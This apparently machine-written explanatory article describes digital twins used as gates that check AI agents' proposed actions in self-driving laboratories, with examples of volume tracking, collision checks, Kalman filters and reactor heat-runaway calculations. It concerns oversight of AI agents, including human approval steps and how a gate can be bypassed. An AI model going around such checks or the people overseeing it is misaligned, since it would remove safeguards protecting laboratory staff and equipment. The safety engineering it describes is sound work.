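# Digital twins as a safety gate for AI-run laboratories and robots

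## What the gate does and where it sits in an AI-run laboratory

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a robot arm, a chemical reactor or a whole laboratory. Data from sensors on the real system keep the model up to date, and people or programs use it to make decisions about the system, including whether an action should go ahead. In a laboratory where an artificial intelligence chooses the experiments, software can try each proposed action in the twin before any hardware moves. A gate, the software step that every action must pass, then allows or refuses the action. Once the action has run, software compares the twin's prediction with the sensor data. If the two keep disagreeing, something is wrong with the model, a sensor or the equipment, and the laboratory may have to stop until someone finds out which.

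### A self-driving laboratory in 2026

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out in a closed loop, where the software uses each result to choose the next experiment. The AI system that proposes the actions is called the agent. In many recent laboratories, the agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described one such laboratory, in Boston, early in 2026. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 model look for cheaper ways to make a protein by cell-free synthesis, a method that uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 decided what went into each reaction. It designed plates of 384 small wells, with four copies of each of 78 recipes per plate, then read the results,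 wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next batch. It also suggested new reagents for the staff to buy.

Each instrument (a liquid dispenser, a centrifuge, an incubator, a plate reader) sat on its own cart. A robotic arm moved plates on and off the instrument, and a track carried them between carts. The dispensers filled each well to 20 microlitres, the plates usually sat at 30°C for 20 hours, and a plate reader then measured the test protein's green fluorescence in each well. People mostly prepared reagents and loaded and unloaded the carts. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 distinct recipes on 480 plates and cut the cost of the protein to $422 a gram, from the previous best of $698.

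Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols and GPT-5 only filled in the recipes, so the model never commanded an arm or a pump itself. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that appeared in *Nature* in November 2026, gives its AI agents more of the work. According to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), the agents search the literature, pick reagents, design the procedure and write the code that runs the instruments, while a separate layer of software checks the programs, tracks the state of each instrument and schedules the work. In one demonstration, the system wrote data into DNA and read it back correctly, which took 11,382 hardware operations, too many for people to review one by one beforehand.

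### How these laboratories fail

Most of what goes wrong is mundane. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, bake and scan powders through the night in search of new materials. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that work there can stop because a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting material runs out. A graduate student then gets an email and a Slack alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that AutoDNA also needed human help after a few equipment failures. In the robotic platform of *La Agente Óptima* (2026), most faults that end an experiment are transient, such as a device disconnecting or a sensor timing out, and restarting the platform clears them. For faults that a restart doesn't clear, Wu, Vecina Tercero and Duoss (2026),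 in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, built a remote-control interface, which operators used to correct three kinds of fault.

Some failures can be harder to notice than a stopped robot. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robots that do chemistry, describes robots dropping a vial, reaching for an object that isn't there, or gripping a rack with one vial out of place. Their laser rangefinders and force sensors don't detect a small spill or a stray vial in their path. Liquid-handling robots also execute whatever code they receive, and a step can fail physically without leaving a trace in the robot's log. *AEGIS* (2026), a monitoring system for these machines, is motivated by the way such errors compound in a closed loop, where a failed step produces bad data and the agent uses it to plan the next experiments.

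Two of the Boston laboratory's 480 plates were faulty, and both had passed its automatic checks. On one, GPT-5 had changed the volume of a fixed ingredient to make room for others, and the wells exceeded their 20-microlitre specification. On the other, an error converting nanolitres to microlitres left only glucose and ribose in every well, so no protein formed. A twin that tracked volumes could have caught the first plate. The second is harder to catch because sugar water in a well is physically harmless, so only a rule about what the reaction needs would have stopped it.

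*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories from researchers at several Chinese institutions, lists dangerous incidents that have been reported: reactions under AI-recommended conditions giving off more heat than the cooling could remove, robot collisions, materials being combined after they were mistaken for one another, and breaches of containment in biological work. The list does not include how often each kind of incident happens.

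The review *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) concludes from existing systems that autonomy fails more often because of physical problems, such as clogged dispensers, drifting instruments and ageing reagents, than because the software picks slightly inferior experiments. This is a judgement rather than a count of failures, but the cases above are consistent with it.

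### Valid code, dangerous action

Tools that check whether code is well formed can't settle whether a laboratory command is safe, because much of what makes it safe or unsafe isn't in the code. An instruction to draw liquid from a certain well is correct when the well is full. The same instruction makes the pipette suck up air if the well is empty, or drives the tips into plastic if someone has left the lid on the plate. Adding solvent to a flask is routine when the flask is cool, but it can throw scalding liquid across the bench when the flask is hotter than the solvent's boiling point.

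Safe-SDL named this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning the distance between a command that is correct as language or code and one that is safe to carry out. It attributes the gap mainly to the nature of language models, which learn from text and so can write a fluent protocol without understanding what the chemicals will do. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, instead emphasizes that a command's safety depends on the live state of the equipment, such as the height of the liquid in a well or a failure earlier in the run, which nobody can determine from the code.

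The second explanation seems more likely to hold as AI models improve. They are improving quickly, and a better model will know more chemistry, but that knowledge won't help it detect a lid it has no data about. A human programmer writing commands from another building would have the same problem.

Most of the examples researchers give are mundane. When the agent in Google's system tried to lower all eight pipette tips into a trough at once, the simulation blocked the move because the tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. *LabEvolver* (2026), another laboratory agent, has a check that stops the robot from picking up a pH meter while its arm still holds a test tube. In the campaign that *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes, the control software rejected a valid request to run a sample because someone was operating the instrument directly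 through the manufacturer's program.

Mistakes are also more serious here than in ordinary computing, where the standard remedy for a failed command is to run it again. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare automated laboratories with cloud computing and find that the analogy fails here. Instruments carry their state from one job to the next, their calibration drifts, and many steps are irreversible. Repeating a step doesn't restore a used reagent or clean a contaminated well. This is the main argument for checking an action before it runs.

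### What makes a model a digital twin

To check a command, the gate needs an up-to-date record of the bench's state and a way to predict how the command would change it. A digital twin supplies both. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (US National Academies, 2024) defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, is updated with data from that system, can make predictions, and informs decisions that have value. The report also describes two-way interaction between the model and the system as central. Data flow from the equipment into the model, and the model's predictions guide decisions about the equipment, either automatically or through a person.

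The two-way link distinguishes a twin from a plain simulation and from a monitoring display. A plain simulation makes predictions from whatever conditions someone typed in. If those conditions are a full plate with the lid off, it will keep predicting that a procedure works even after the real plate is empty. A monitoring display shows the current temperature, but it can't predict the temperature ten minutes after the agent adds a reagent, and it sends nothing back to the equipment. Berkeley Lab compares a static model to a paper map and a twin to a GPS map, which tracks the car's position and uses current traffic to predict the arrival time.

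The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from technology planning at NASA, where it meant a highly realistic simulation of an individual spacecraft or aircraft that mirrored the life of its "flying twin". It built on Michael Grieves's 2005 work on managing products over their lifetime. The term is now used more loosely, and several experts told the committee that it has no agreed definition. A laboratory twin can be fairly simple. Google's VERID is closer to a detailed inventory record than to a realistic simulation. It tracks where each plate, tip and lid is and how much liquid each well holds, and it updates the record as steps run.

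### One pass through the cycle

The gate sits between the agent and the hardware. In Safe-SDL's design, the agent plans in the top layer, the hardware acts in the bottom layer, and the middle layer contains the twin and has final control over which commands reach the hardware. The gate works only if every command to the hardware passes through it. A person who operates an instrument from the manufacturer's program, as in the case above, bypasses the gate, and the twin is out of date from then on unless sensors or logs capture the change.

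Suppose the agent has just filled a plate and *proposes* to move it from the deck into the plate reader and take a reading.

Software then copies the current state of the twin and runs the action on the copy to *predict* what will happen. The run checks whether the plate is where the arm will reach for it, whether the reader's drawer is open, whether another plate is already inside, and whether the lid is off. A more advanced twin also predicts the reading from what the dispensers put in each well.

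Next, the gate *decides* whether to allow the action by comparing its predicted course with the operating limits, the stated bounds within which work is allowed. A useful refusal includes the reason, for example that the plate reader already holds a plate, so that the agent can propose something else. Safe-SDL combines this and the neighbouring steps into a formal transaction, which also locks the equipment so that no other program can use it in the meantime.

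If the gate lets the action through, the hardware *executes* it, so the arm moves the plate and the reader measures it. Software can then *compare* the prediction with what the sensors recorded, checking whether the gripper closed on something as wide as a plate, whether the drawer shut, and whether the readings are near the predicted ones.

One odd reading is probably noise, but if every plate since yesterday has come out dimmer than predicted, a person or program has to *diagnose* the cause. The twin may have the wrong volume for the wells, which is an error in the model. The reader's detector may have drifted and be losing sensitivity. Or a pipette tip may be partly blocked, so that the wells hold less than they should. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the wrong one can do harm. For example, adjusting the model to fit a failing detector makes the readings match the predictions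 again but leaves the fault in place.

The last step is to *continue or pause*. Some equipment has to stay on during a pause, such as an incubator keeping a plate of living cells warm. An up-to-date twin makes a short pause much less wasteful. In one of Google's tests, the plate reader reported an error after the robot had finished pipetting. The twin had recorded the completed work, so the agent took the plate out, recalibrated the empty reader and finished the measurement without filling a new plate.

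Safe-SDL calls the two halves of this cycle forward prediction, which is the run in the twin before the action, and backward reconciliation, which is the comparison of the prediction with the result afterwards. The gate needs both because without reconciliation it would keep using a model that has become inaccurate, and reconciliation alone can detect a crash only after it has happened.

### Interlocks and people

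Every gate will sometimes be wrong, if only because its model leaves things out, so laboratories also need safeguards that don't depend on the model. An interlock is a simple device or circuit that acts without the twin or the agent, such as a switch that cuts the power when a door opens. Safe-SDL gives the related example of pressure vessels, whose rupture disks and relief valves release the pressure even if all the control software has failed. These devices act late and can't distinguish a good experiment from a bad one, but a wrong equation in the twin doesn't affect them.

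People are involved at the start and end of the cycle. Under Osprey, a framework that Safe-SDL discusses, a person approves the agent's whole plan before any hardware moves. *La Agente Óptima* sends a fault to a person when it occurs twice in a row, however harmless it looks. Researchers disagree about how much human involvement a laboratory needs. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, quoted by Turner, objected that AutoDNA's users set up an operation and are then no longer involved. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, answered that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorization and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

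Human approval also covers the purpose of an experiment, which the twin can't assess. AutoDNA first tests its instrument code in a simulation, which might catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the instrument. But a procedure for making something harmful can pass every such test without a spill, a collision or an out-of-range temperature. Turner argues that screening for misuse therefore has to be a separate assessment of the experiment's purpose.

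## Building the twin and keeping it in step with the laboratory

The information a twin needs depends on what could go wrong in the laboratory. To predict that a robot arm will hit a shelf, it needs the shapes and positions of the equipment and the way each joint moves. To predict that a pipette will draw air, it needs the volume of liquid in every well and trough. To stop a plate from being put into a closed drawer, it needs to track device states, such as open or closed and empty or occupied. Predicting overheating takes more work, because the twin has to calculate how fast a reaction gives off heat and how fast the cooling removes it.

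The gate can't check anything the twin leaves out. Delley and colleagues had an agent dilute dyes across a plate in eleven steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. The plan passed every check in VERID, which simulates volumes, tips and positions but not dye settling. In the actual run, the pipette worked at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye collected, and carried about 70% of the dye forward at each step instead of 50%.

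Some laboratory twins do cover heat and chemistry. Darvish, Sohal and colleagues (2026), in *MATTERIX*, combine a physics engine for robots, liquids and powders with a second program for device states, heat and reactions. The second program gets each object's temperature from a heat balance:

mass × heat capacity × rate of temperature change = sum of the heat flows in and out

The twin calculates the speed of a reaction from a rate constant, k = A exp(−E/RT), which rises with the temperature T. R is the gas constant, and A and E are constants for the particular reaction. Chemists estimate A and E from experience, and Darvish and colleagues warn against treating them as exact. The heat flows they list come from heaters, objects in contact and the surrounding air. A twin meant to prevent a runaway reaction would also need to include the heat from the reaction itself.

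More detailed models take longer to run. *Safe-SDL* recommends simple models for routine work, such as one that assigns a single temperature to the whole contents of a vessel, because they can check an action in under a second. It reserves slow, detailed simulations for extreme conditions, possible runaways and new materials. New materials are the hardest case, because a detailed simulation doesn't help much if nobody has measured how fast the material reacts.

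### Two ways to build a twin

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) built a twin of a robotic biology laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, largely by hand. They began with computer-aided design (CAD) models of the robots from manufacturers and public collections. These models were only shapes, so the team measured where the joints sat on the real robots and placed joints at the same points in the models to make them move. They added collision shapes, the outlines that the simulation uses to detect contact, and wrote drivers that turn commands for the real robots into movements of the simulated ones. Finally, they measured the room and put each simulated robot in its place. The same control software runs the real and simulated laboratories, and only the modules that connect it to the robots differ.

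Hsu and colleagues positioned the robots in the twin only approximately, not to the millimetre. This was enough to detect a collision when a robot placed or fetched a plate, because their robots move only between fixed positions that someone has set in advance. An arm that plans its own path across a crowded bench would need a more precise layout. PRISM also leaves out the physics of liquids, chemistry and biology, so a researcher still reviews each protocol after it passes.

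Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, gave most of this work to AI agents. At the University of Toronto, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model start from photographs of the laboratory, any model numbers that people can supply, and the network addresses through which software controls each device. They build the twin in roughly this order:

1. The agent identifies each device in the photographs and searches for an existing CAD model or robot description file.
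2. If it finds none, it estimates the device's dimensions from the manufacturer's documents and from objects of known size in the pictures. It then writes Python code that assembles the frame, housing and doors from simple shapes.
3. It renders the model, compares the result with the photographs and adjusts the proportions until they agree.
4. It adds joints, with an axis and limits for each moving part, and records any values that are missing or uncertain.
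5. It places all the devices in one scene. A camera on the robot's wrist then photographs the real laboratory from several positions, and the agent shifts the simulated devices until the rendered views line up with the real ones.

The agent also writes a simulated version of each device that accepts the same commands as the real one, at a different network address. Sharing commands makes rehearsals realistic, but a wrong address could send rehearsal commands to the real instrument.

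The camera correction in the last step is very important. In one demonstration, the agents designed and 3D-printed a vial holder and calculated where the finished part would be on the printer's bed. Images from the wrist camera showed that the holder was about 12 millimetres from that position and rotated by more than 3 degrees. It had to fit into a slot with a quarter of a millimetre of clearance on each side. Even after the camera correction, the robot had to use a force sensor to guide the holder into the slot.

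Cameras also miss whatever is out of view. On another machine, Bai and colleagues needed an operator's help to work out how far a needle should go into a vial, because the images didn't show it.

*CoEnv*, a system for coordinating several robot arms, rebuilds the workspace from two or three fixed depth cameras, which record the colour of each point and its distance. Software picks out each object in each view, estimates its position and orientation, and averages the estimates. It then corrects the assumed camera positions by comparing rendered images with real ones. *CoEnv* (2026) reports that errors of 2 to 3 millimetres per arm could still stop two arms from gripping a ball between them. The method also needs rigid objects, 3D models prepared in advance and a scene in which nothing else moves. Glassware is also difficult. The Acceleration Consortium's *Lab for AI and automation*, in Toronto,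 lists transparent, flexible and fragile labware among the things that robots still perceive badly.

### Following the laboratory as it changes

Once the twin exists, software has to keep it current. The simplest method is polling, or checking each device's status at regular intervals. In the Toronto system, a monitoring program polls the devices and copies the results into the twin. This works for anything a device can report, such as whether its door is open. But Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure.

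Many objects on a laboratory bench can't send data to the twin. Liquid-handling robots don't usually have a sensor for the volume in each of a plate's 96 wells, so the twin has to calculate it from a log of commands. If a well held 200 microlitres and the pipette took 50, then 150 should remain. VERID keeps track of these volumes from one program to the next and through hardware faults, whereas PyLabRobot, the open-source software it builds on, tracks them only within a single script. VERID also synchronises the log, the video and the instrument readings, so that a person or an agent can match an odd result to the step that produced it.

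A log records what the software commanded, which may not be what happened. If a pipette takes 51 microlitres each time the software commands 50, then after twenty draws from the same trough, the twin's value for the remaining volume will be 20 microlitres too high, and the log won't show the error. Occasionally weighing the trough or measuring the height of the liquid would correct the error before it grew.

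Sometimes software can infer a state from a sensor meant for something else. The Toronto agents had to open a drawer on a chromatograph, an instrument that separates mixtures for analysis, and estimate how far the drawer had moved. They assumed that it moved with the gripper while the gripper was pulling it. When the force on the robot's wrist dropped, they assumed that the drawer had come loose from the gripper and stopped there. The estimate would have been wrong if the drawer had kept sliding.

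### Estimating a temperature with a Kalman filter

Even when a thermometer reads a temperature directly, the reading contains some noise, and any prediction of the temperature contains some error. A Kalman filter combines the two and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. It describes each uncertainty by a variance, which is the square of the typical error.

Let T be the current estimate of the temperature and P its variance. The filter first *predicts* the temperature at the next step:

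- T′ = T + the change that the heat balance predicts
- P′ = P + Q

Q is the variance that the model's imperfections add during one step. (This is a simplified version for short steps. The full version also allows for the way cooling shrinks or a reaction magnifies an error in the starting temperature.) When a sensor reading y arrives, with noise of variance R, the filter *updates* the estimate:

- K = P′ / (P′ + R)
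- new T = T′ + K × (y − T′)
- new P = (1 − K) × P′

The term y − T′ is the residual, the measured value minus the predicted one, and K sets the fraction of it that the filter adds to the prediction. If the sensor is very noisy, K is close to zero and the estimate stays near the prediction. If the prediction is poor, K is close to one and the estimate is close to the measured value.

In an invented example, a reaction in a small reactor gives off slightly more heat than the cooling jacket removes. The estimated temperature is 40.0°C with a typical error of 0.2°C, so P is 0.04. The heat balance predicts a rise of 0.5°C over the next minute, and Q is 0.05. The predicted temperature is therefore 40.5°C, with a variance of 0.09 and a typical error of 0.3°C. The sensor, whose typical error is 0.4°C (R = 0.16), then reads 41.0°C. K is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36, so the filter adds 36% of the 0.5°C residual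 to the prediction, and the new estimate is 40.68°C. Its variance is 0.64 × 0.09, or about 0.058, so its typical error is 0.24°C, which is smaller than that of either the prediction or the sensor alone.

If readings stop arriving, the filter can keep predicting. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), a study of a twin of Purdue University's research nuclear reactor, describes a filter that does this whenever the network loses data. The estimate gets less certain with each missed reading. In the invented reactor, ten minutes without a reading would add Q ten times and raise the typical error from 0.24°C to about 0.75°C.

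With matrices in place of single numbers, the same method can estimate quantities that have no sensor, as long as the model links them to something measured. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) gives the example of a simulated tank with a thermometer but no sensor for reagent concentration. The reaction gives off heat, so a tank that is warmer than predicted probably contains more reagent than predicted, and the filter can correct both predictions. *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026) applies a version for nonlinear equations to an industrial process for making polymers. It estimates a dozen quantities from two temperatures, a pressure and two feed measurements.

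A filter can also estimate the model's parameters. The one in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) tracks how much heat the reaction releases and how easily heat passes into the cooling jacket. Heat passes less easily as deposits build up in the jacket, so tracking this can keep a twin accurate as the equipment ages. But the filter can adjust only what its model contains. In one of the study's scenarios, the simulated reactor includes the gel effect, in which a reaction speeds up as the mixture thickens, and the filter's model doesn't. The filter can then account for the extra heat only by changing its existing parameters, even if their true values haven't changed.

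### How a twin goes stale

Suppose a person moves a rack of vials to the other side of the bench. The rack has no electronics, so polling can't find it. No command moved it, so the log doesn't show the change either. When the agent asks for a vial, the twin predicts a clear path to a full rack. In the real laboratory, the gripper closes on nothing, or the arm hits the rack in its new place.

A stale rack position is harder for the gate to detect than a missing temperature reading. When temperature readings stop, the Kalman filter's variance grows, so the gate has a measure of how uncertain the estimate has become. A stored position usually has no such measure, so it looks as reliable after a week as it did after a second. One remedy is to store the time when a sensor or a person last confirmed each entry, and to require a new check before any action that depends on an old entry.

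The systems above differ in how often they check the real scene. Before the arm starts a task, MATTERIX locates the objects with a camera and updates the twin. CoEnv's robots replay a movement the agent worked out in the twin, without correcting it along the way, so the grasp would probably fail if someone moved a cube in the meantime. More cameras would help, but people would still have to report some changes. If someone tops up a trough with a similar-looking clear liquid, a camera might show the new level but not the new contents.

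### Calibration and validation on RoboChem-Flex

An up-to-date twin can still make bad predictions if its equations or parameters are wrong. Calibration means adjusting the parameters until the twin agrees with measurements. Validation means testing the twin's predictions on runs that weren't used for calibration. The two need separate data because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any set of past results, including the noise in them.

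Bai and colleagues used agents to build a twin of RoboChem-Flex, a machine that runs light-driven reactions in thin tubing, and to keep the twin in step with it. In the machine, a packet of liquid with gas at each end travels through a coil under a lamp and on to an analyser. The twin has to predict when the packet will arrive, because the packet's speed determines how long it is exposed to the light, and a late packet could miss the analyser. Starting from the machine's published description, CAD files, photographs and basic controls, the agents built the twin and a model of the machine's 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. They then refined the model through trials on the real machine.

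Optical sensors along the tubing detect whether liquid or gas is passing. In the transport model, a boundary between the two reaches the next sensor once the pump has pushed through a fixed volume D, so the integral of the pump's flow rate q over the journey equals D. Pausing the pump delays the arrival by the length of the pause, and halving its speed doubles the remaining time.

The agents calibrated the model with five runs at three flow rates. The runs gave a D of 1,544 microlitres from the liquid handler to the reactor's inlet and 3,923 microlitres through the reactor. At 780 microlitres a minute, the model therefore predicts that a boundary takes 301.7 seconds to cross the reactor.

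They validated the model on four other runs, including one with a pause in pumping, one with a packet of half the usual size, and one with a slower injection. These runs contained twelve journeys between sensors, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes. The measured times were all within 1.4 seconds of the predictions, an error of less than half a percent. In a later test with a 45-second pause, the model predicted that liquid would flow past the outlet for 94.60 seconds, and the sensor recorded 94.48.

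These results are very good, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The tests used acetonitrile, a common solvent, with the lamp off and the analyser disconnected. Several of the twelve journeys belonged to the same packet, so they weren't twelve independent tests. The forecast for the 45-second pause also started from the first sensor's measurement of the packet in that run. A gate that has to decide before the packet exists would need to predict its size as well. The model also assumes that the packet stays in one piece, but one packet broke up in the later chemistry runs, and the team excluded it.

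The agents also tried a more detailed model, which included friction in the tubing and compression of the gas. On the test packets, both models had an average error of about 1.8 microlitres. Bai and colleagues kept the simpler one because it had fewer values to fit and didn't require a figure for the gas pressure. The detailed model may still be useful for comparing tubing or reactor sizes, which the simple one can't do without a new calibration.

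### An accuracy record for each operation

A twin that predicts flow in a tube well may still predict a grasp or a reaction poorly. *Safe-SDL* therefore calls for documented accuracy bounds on the simple models. These bounds help set the margin, which is the distance the gate keeps from an operating limit. Published tests show how much accuracy varies between operations.

| Operation | Result | Conditions |
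|---|---|---|
| Moving liquid through tubing (Bai and colleagues) | Times within 1.4 seconds over 5 to 10 minutes | Acetonitrile, lamp off |
| Pouring water (Darvish and colleagues) | 59.6 ± 7.9 mL in reality, 61.3 ± 4.4 mL in the twin | Ten trials, slightly different starting volumes |
| Picking up and placing a beaker (Darvish and colleagues) | 9 of 12 attempts succeeded | Position estimated by camera |
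| Turning iodide into iodine (Darvish and colleagues) | Faster in the twin than in reality | Room temperature, rate estimated by chemists |
| Gripping a ball with two arms (*CoEnv*) | Position errors of about 2 to 3 mm per arm | Fixed depth cameras |

A gate deciding whether a pour will fit into a partly full beaker has to allow for the variation between pours as well as the average error. The twin's average error was less than 2 millilitres, but the real pours varied almost twice as much as the simulated ones. For the iodide reaction, the result is given only as "faster", with no figure for setting a margin, so the twin would need calibration before a gate could use it to time the next step.

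Errors in a twin can also block safe work. In one pouring trial, the simulated beaker fell off the table because the simulated table was the wrong size, but the real robot completed the pour. A gate relying on that simulation would have blocked a safe action (a false refusal).

An accuracy record applies to the equipment and materials used in the tests. New tubing on RoboChem-Flex would change D, and a thicker liquid might behave differently from acetonitrile, so either change requires new validation runs. The laboratory should rule out a faulty sensor before changing any parameters.

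## Predicting what a proposed action will do

A digital twin can predict only the problems its model covers. A model that tracks liquid volumes needs almost no computing and can stop a pipette from overfilling a well, but it cannot predict temperature changes. Predicting the temperature at every point in a stirred reactor requires a detailed simulation, which may take hours to run.

### Keeping count of volumes, tips and lids

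The check that needs the least computation tracks what each step should change. In VERID, Google's twin for a liquid-handling robot, the agent submits a command block, a short program for one stage of an experiment. The controller copies the live twin and runs the block on the copy, updating the volumes, tips and positions after each step as if the step had worked. If a step draws 50 microlitres from a well that holds 40, the simulated run fails at that step. The simulation adds the length of each incubation to its clock without waiting, so hours of laboratory work take little time to check.

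Working on a copy lets the agent try many versions of a plan without altering the record of the real bench. When the agent sends a block to the hardware, VERID checks it again against the live twin, because the bench may have changed since the agent tested the plan.

This kind of check catches empty wells, overfilled wells, missing tips and lids left on plates. It also catches simple misfits, such as the row of eight tips that was 0.8 millimetres too long for its trough. After the check blocked that step, the agent in Delley and colleagues' experiment changed its plan without human help. It mixed the trough's contents with seven tips, which span 63.0 millimetres, and took samples with four tips at a time.

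The records also ruled out a simpler plan in the same experiment, which was to dilute dye stocks of unknown strength without measuring them first. The target was 12 millilitres in troughs that hold 15.7, and a strong stock would have needed more water than the trough had room for. The agent therefore planned to measure each stock before adding water.

Bookkeeping misses any effect it doesn't track. The seven-tip plan passed the check, but concentrated dye clung to the tips used to mix the trough and later washed into the wells. The agent traced the error only afterwards. VERID also has rules against combining incompatible chemicals, but Delley and colleagues used only food colouring and water, so their experiments didn't test those rules.

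### Checking the path of a moving arm

A robot arm can hit a rack during a movement even if its start and end positions are clear of obstacles. Its elbow may also hit something while its gripper follows a clear path. A useful geometry check therefore covers the swept volume, which is the space any part of the arm passes through during the movement.

*CoEnv*, the system for several robot arms, calculates this volume before each movement. The twin supplies the joint angles at the start and end, and software fills in the angles between them:

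q(α) = (1 − α) × q_start + α × q_end

As α, the fraction of the movement completed, goes from 0 to 1, each joint turns steadily from its starting angle to its final angle. The software uses these angles to calculate where each part of each arm will be along the way. If the swept volumes of any two arms (the space each arm passes through) overlap, the software discards the movement and the agent has to replan.

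Checking only a few positions along a movement takes less computation but can miss collisions. If an arm 0.8 metres long turns through a quarter circle, its tip travels 1.26 metres. With ten equal steps, the checked positions of the tip are almost 13 centimetres apart, so the arm could hit a vial between them without the check detecting it. Checking swept volumes can reject safe movements because it ignores timing, for example when one arm would have left the shared space before the other arrived.

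No two arms collided in *CoEnv*'s 100 runs on real robots. That is encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, and *CoEnv* reports no comparison without the check. The final check also covers only collisions between arms. Contact with objects can be detected only earlier, when the agent's program runs in the twin's physics engine, and the twin doesn't include objects that the cameras missed.

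Checking progress during a task also makes it more likely to succeed. *CoEnv* can check at critical points, for example, whether the gripper is lined up before it closes. In a version that chose one movement at a time, removing these checkpoints cut the average success rate from 50% to 20%.

### Predicting the temperature of a small reactor

Predicting temperature requires a model that calculates how quantities change over time. In the invented reactor, the contents have a heat capacity, C, of 1.6 kilojoules per °C. A cooling jacket at a temperature, Tj, of 20°C removes 5 watts for each degree by which the contents are warmer than the jacket, a figure written UA. The contents start at 20°C, and the operating limit is 60°C. The agent wants to add a reagent that releases all of its 120 kilojoules of heat as soon as it is added.

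The heat balance is:

C dT/dt = q − UA(T − Tj)

The left side is the rate at which heat builds up in the contents. On the right, q is the rate at which the reaction releases heat, and the other term is the rate at which the jacket removes it. The model ignores heat lost to the air and the reagent's heat capacity.

If the agent adds everything at once and the twin counts no cooling, the temperature rises by 120 / 1.6 = 75°C, to 95°C. If the agent adds the reagent evenly over a time t, the temperature peaks at the end of the addition:

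T_peak = Tj + (q / UA) × (1 − e^(−UA × t / C))

| Time taken to add the reagent | Rate of heat release | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, no cooling counted | – | 95°C |
| 5 minutes | 400 W | 68.7°C |
| 10 minutes | 200 W | 53.9°C |
| 30 minutes | 67 W | 33.3°C |

At 60°C the jacket removes 5 × 40 = 200 watts. The 10-minute plan releases heat at that rate, so in this model it could not heat the contents past 60°C however long it continued. The 5-minute plan releases heat twice as fast, and the contents pass the limit in less than four minutes.

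The agent has a reason to prefer faster plans, because shorter additions allow more experiments a day. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* treats the trade-off between speed and cooling as a control problem. Its controller cuts the feed when the cooling is overloaded and restores it when capacity returns. A twin of such a reactor has to include the controller, or its predicted feed won't match the real one.

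The 5-minute plan also shows why a prediction has to cover the whole course of an action. Half an hour after the start, the contents are back at 20.4°C, so a check of only the final state would miss the more than two minutes the reactor spent above its limit. That may be long enough to spoil the product or start another reaction. *Safe-SDL* therefore defines safety as a property of the whole run. It describes the operating limits as a set of allowed states, and a system that starts inside the set has to stay inside it. For the same reason, the prediction has to continue after the last command, until temperatures and other changing quantities have settled.

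### When reagent builds up unreacted

All the figures above depend on the assumption that the reagent reacts as soon as it arrives. In that case, stopping the pump stops the release of heat. If the reaction is slow, unreacted reagent accumulates in the vessel and can keep releasing heat after the pump has stopped.

To predict this, the twin needs a second equation for the amount of unreacted reagent, n:

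dn/dt = feed rate − k(T) × n

Here k is the rate constant, which rises with temperature. The heat release q is now k(T) × n multiplied by the heat that each unit of reagent gives off, so it depends on what is already in the vessel.

Suppose half of the reagent is still unreacted at 30°C and then reacts faster than the jacket can remove the heat. The contents would warm by half of the 75°C rise, or 37.5°C, and reach 67.5°C. This could happen even on the 30-minute plan, for which the simple model predicts a peak of 33.3°C.

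Once the contents start to warm, the reaction can release heat faster than the jacket removes it, which is how a thermal runaway develops. Between 30°C and 60°C, the jacket's cooling rises fourfold, from 50 to 200 watts, but a reaction that doubles in speed every 10°C becomes eight times as fast, as long as there is enough reagent left. If the cooling fails, the temperature rise is proportional to the amount of unreacted material, according to a bulletin from the European Commission's Major Accident Hazards Bureau (MAHB). The temperature at the end of that rise may then start a decomposition reaction, which releases still more heat. The invented reactor's model doesn't include decomposition, so it couldn't predict this stage.

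In a 1988 study of reactors that receive one reagent gradually, Westerterp found that slight overcooling can lead to overheating, because the reaction slows down and unreacted reagent accumulates. A twin without the second equation would predict that a colder start is safer. If the real vessel is colder than predicted during the feed, the reagent might not be reacting.

### Detailed simulations of reactions and fluids

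Even with both equations, the twin assigns one temperature and one concentration to the whole vessel. If the stirring is poor, the reagent may react mostly near the inlet and create a hot spot above 60°C while the average temperature stays well below that. Computational fluid dynamics can predict such a hot spot by dividing the liquid into many small cells and calculating how liquid, heat and chemicals move between neighbouring cells at each moment. In principle, the same method could have predicted how dense dye would settle at the bottom of VERID's wells.

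Such a simulation is slow, so a laboratory can run it in advance for a range of feed rates and stirring speeds, then have the gate look up the results. This works for a process the laboratory repeats often, but less well when the agent keeps changing the recipe, because each new mixture may have a different viscosity and reaction rate.

Darvish and colleagues' MATTERIX can check whether a whole workflow fits together, including steps where the robot's work affects the chemistry, but it models some parts in more detail than others.

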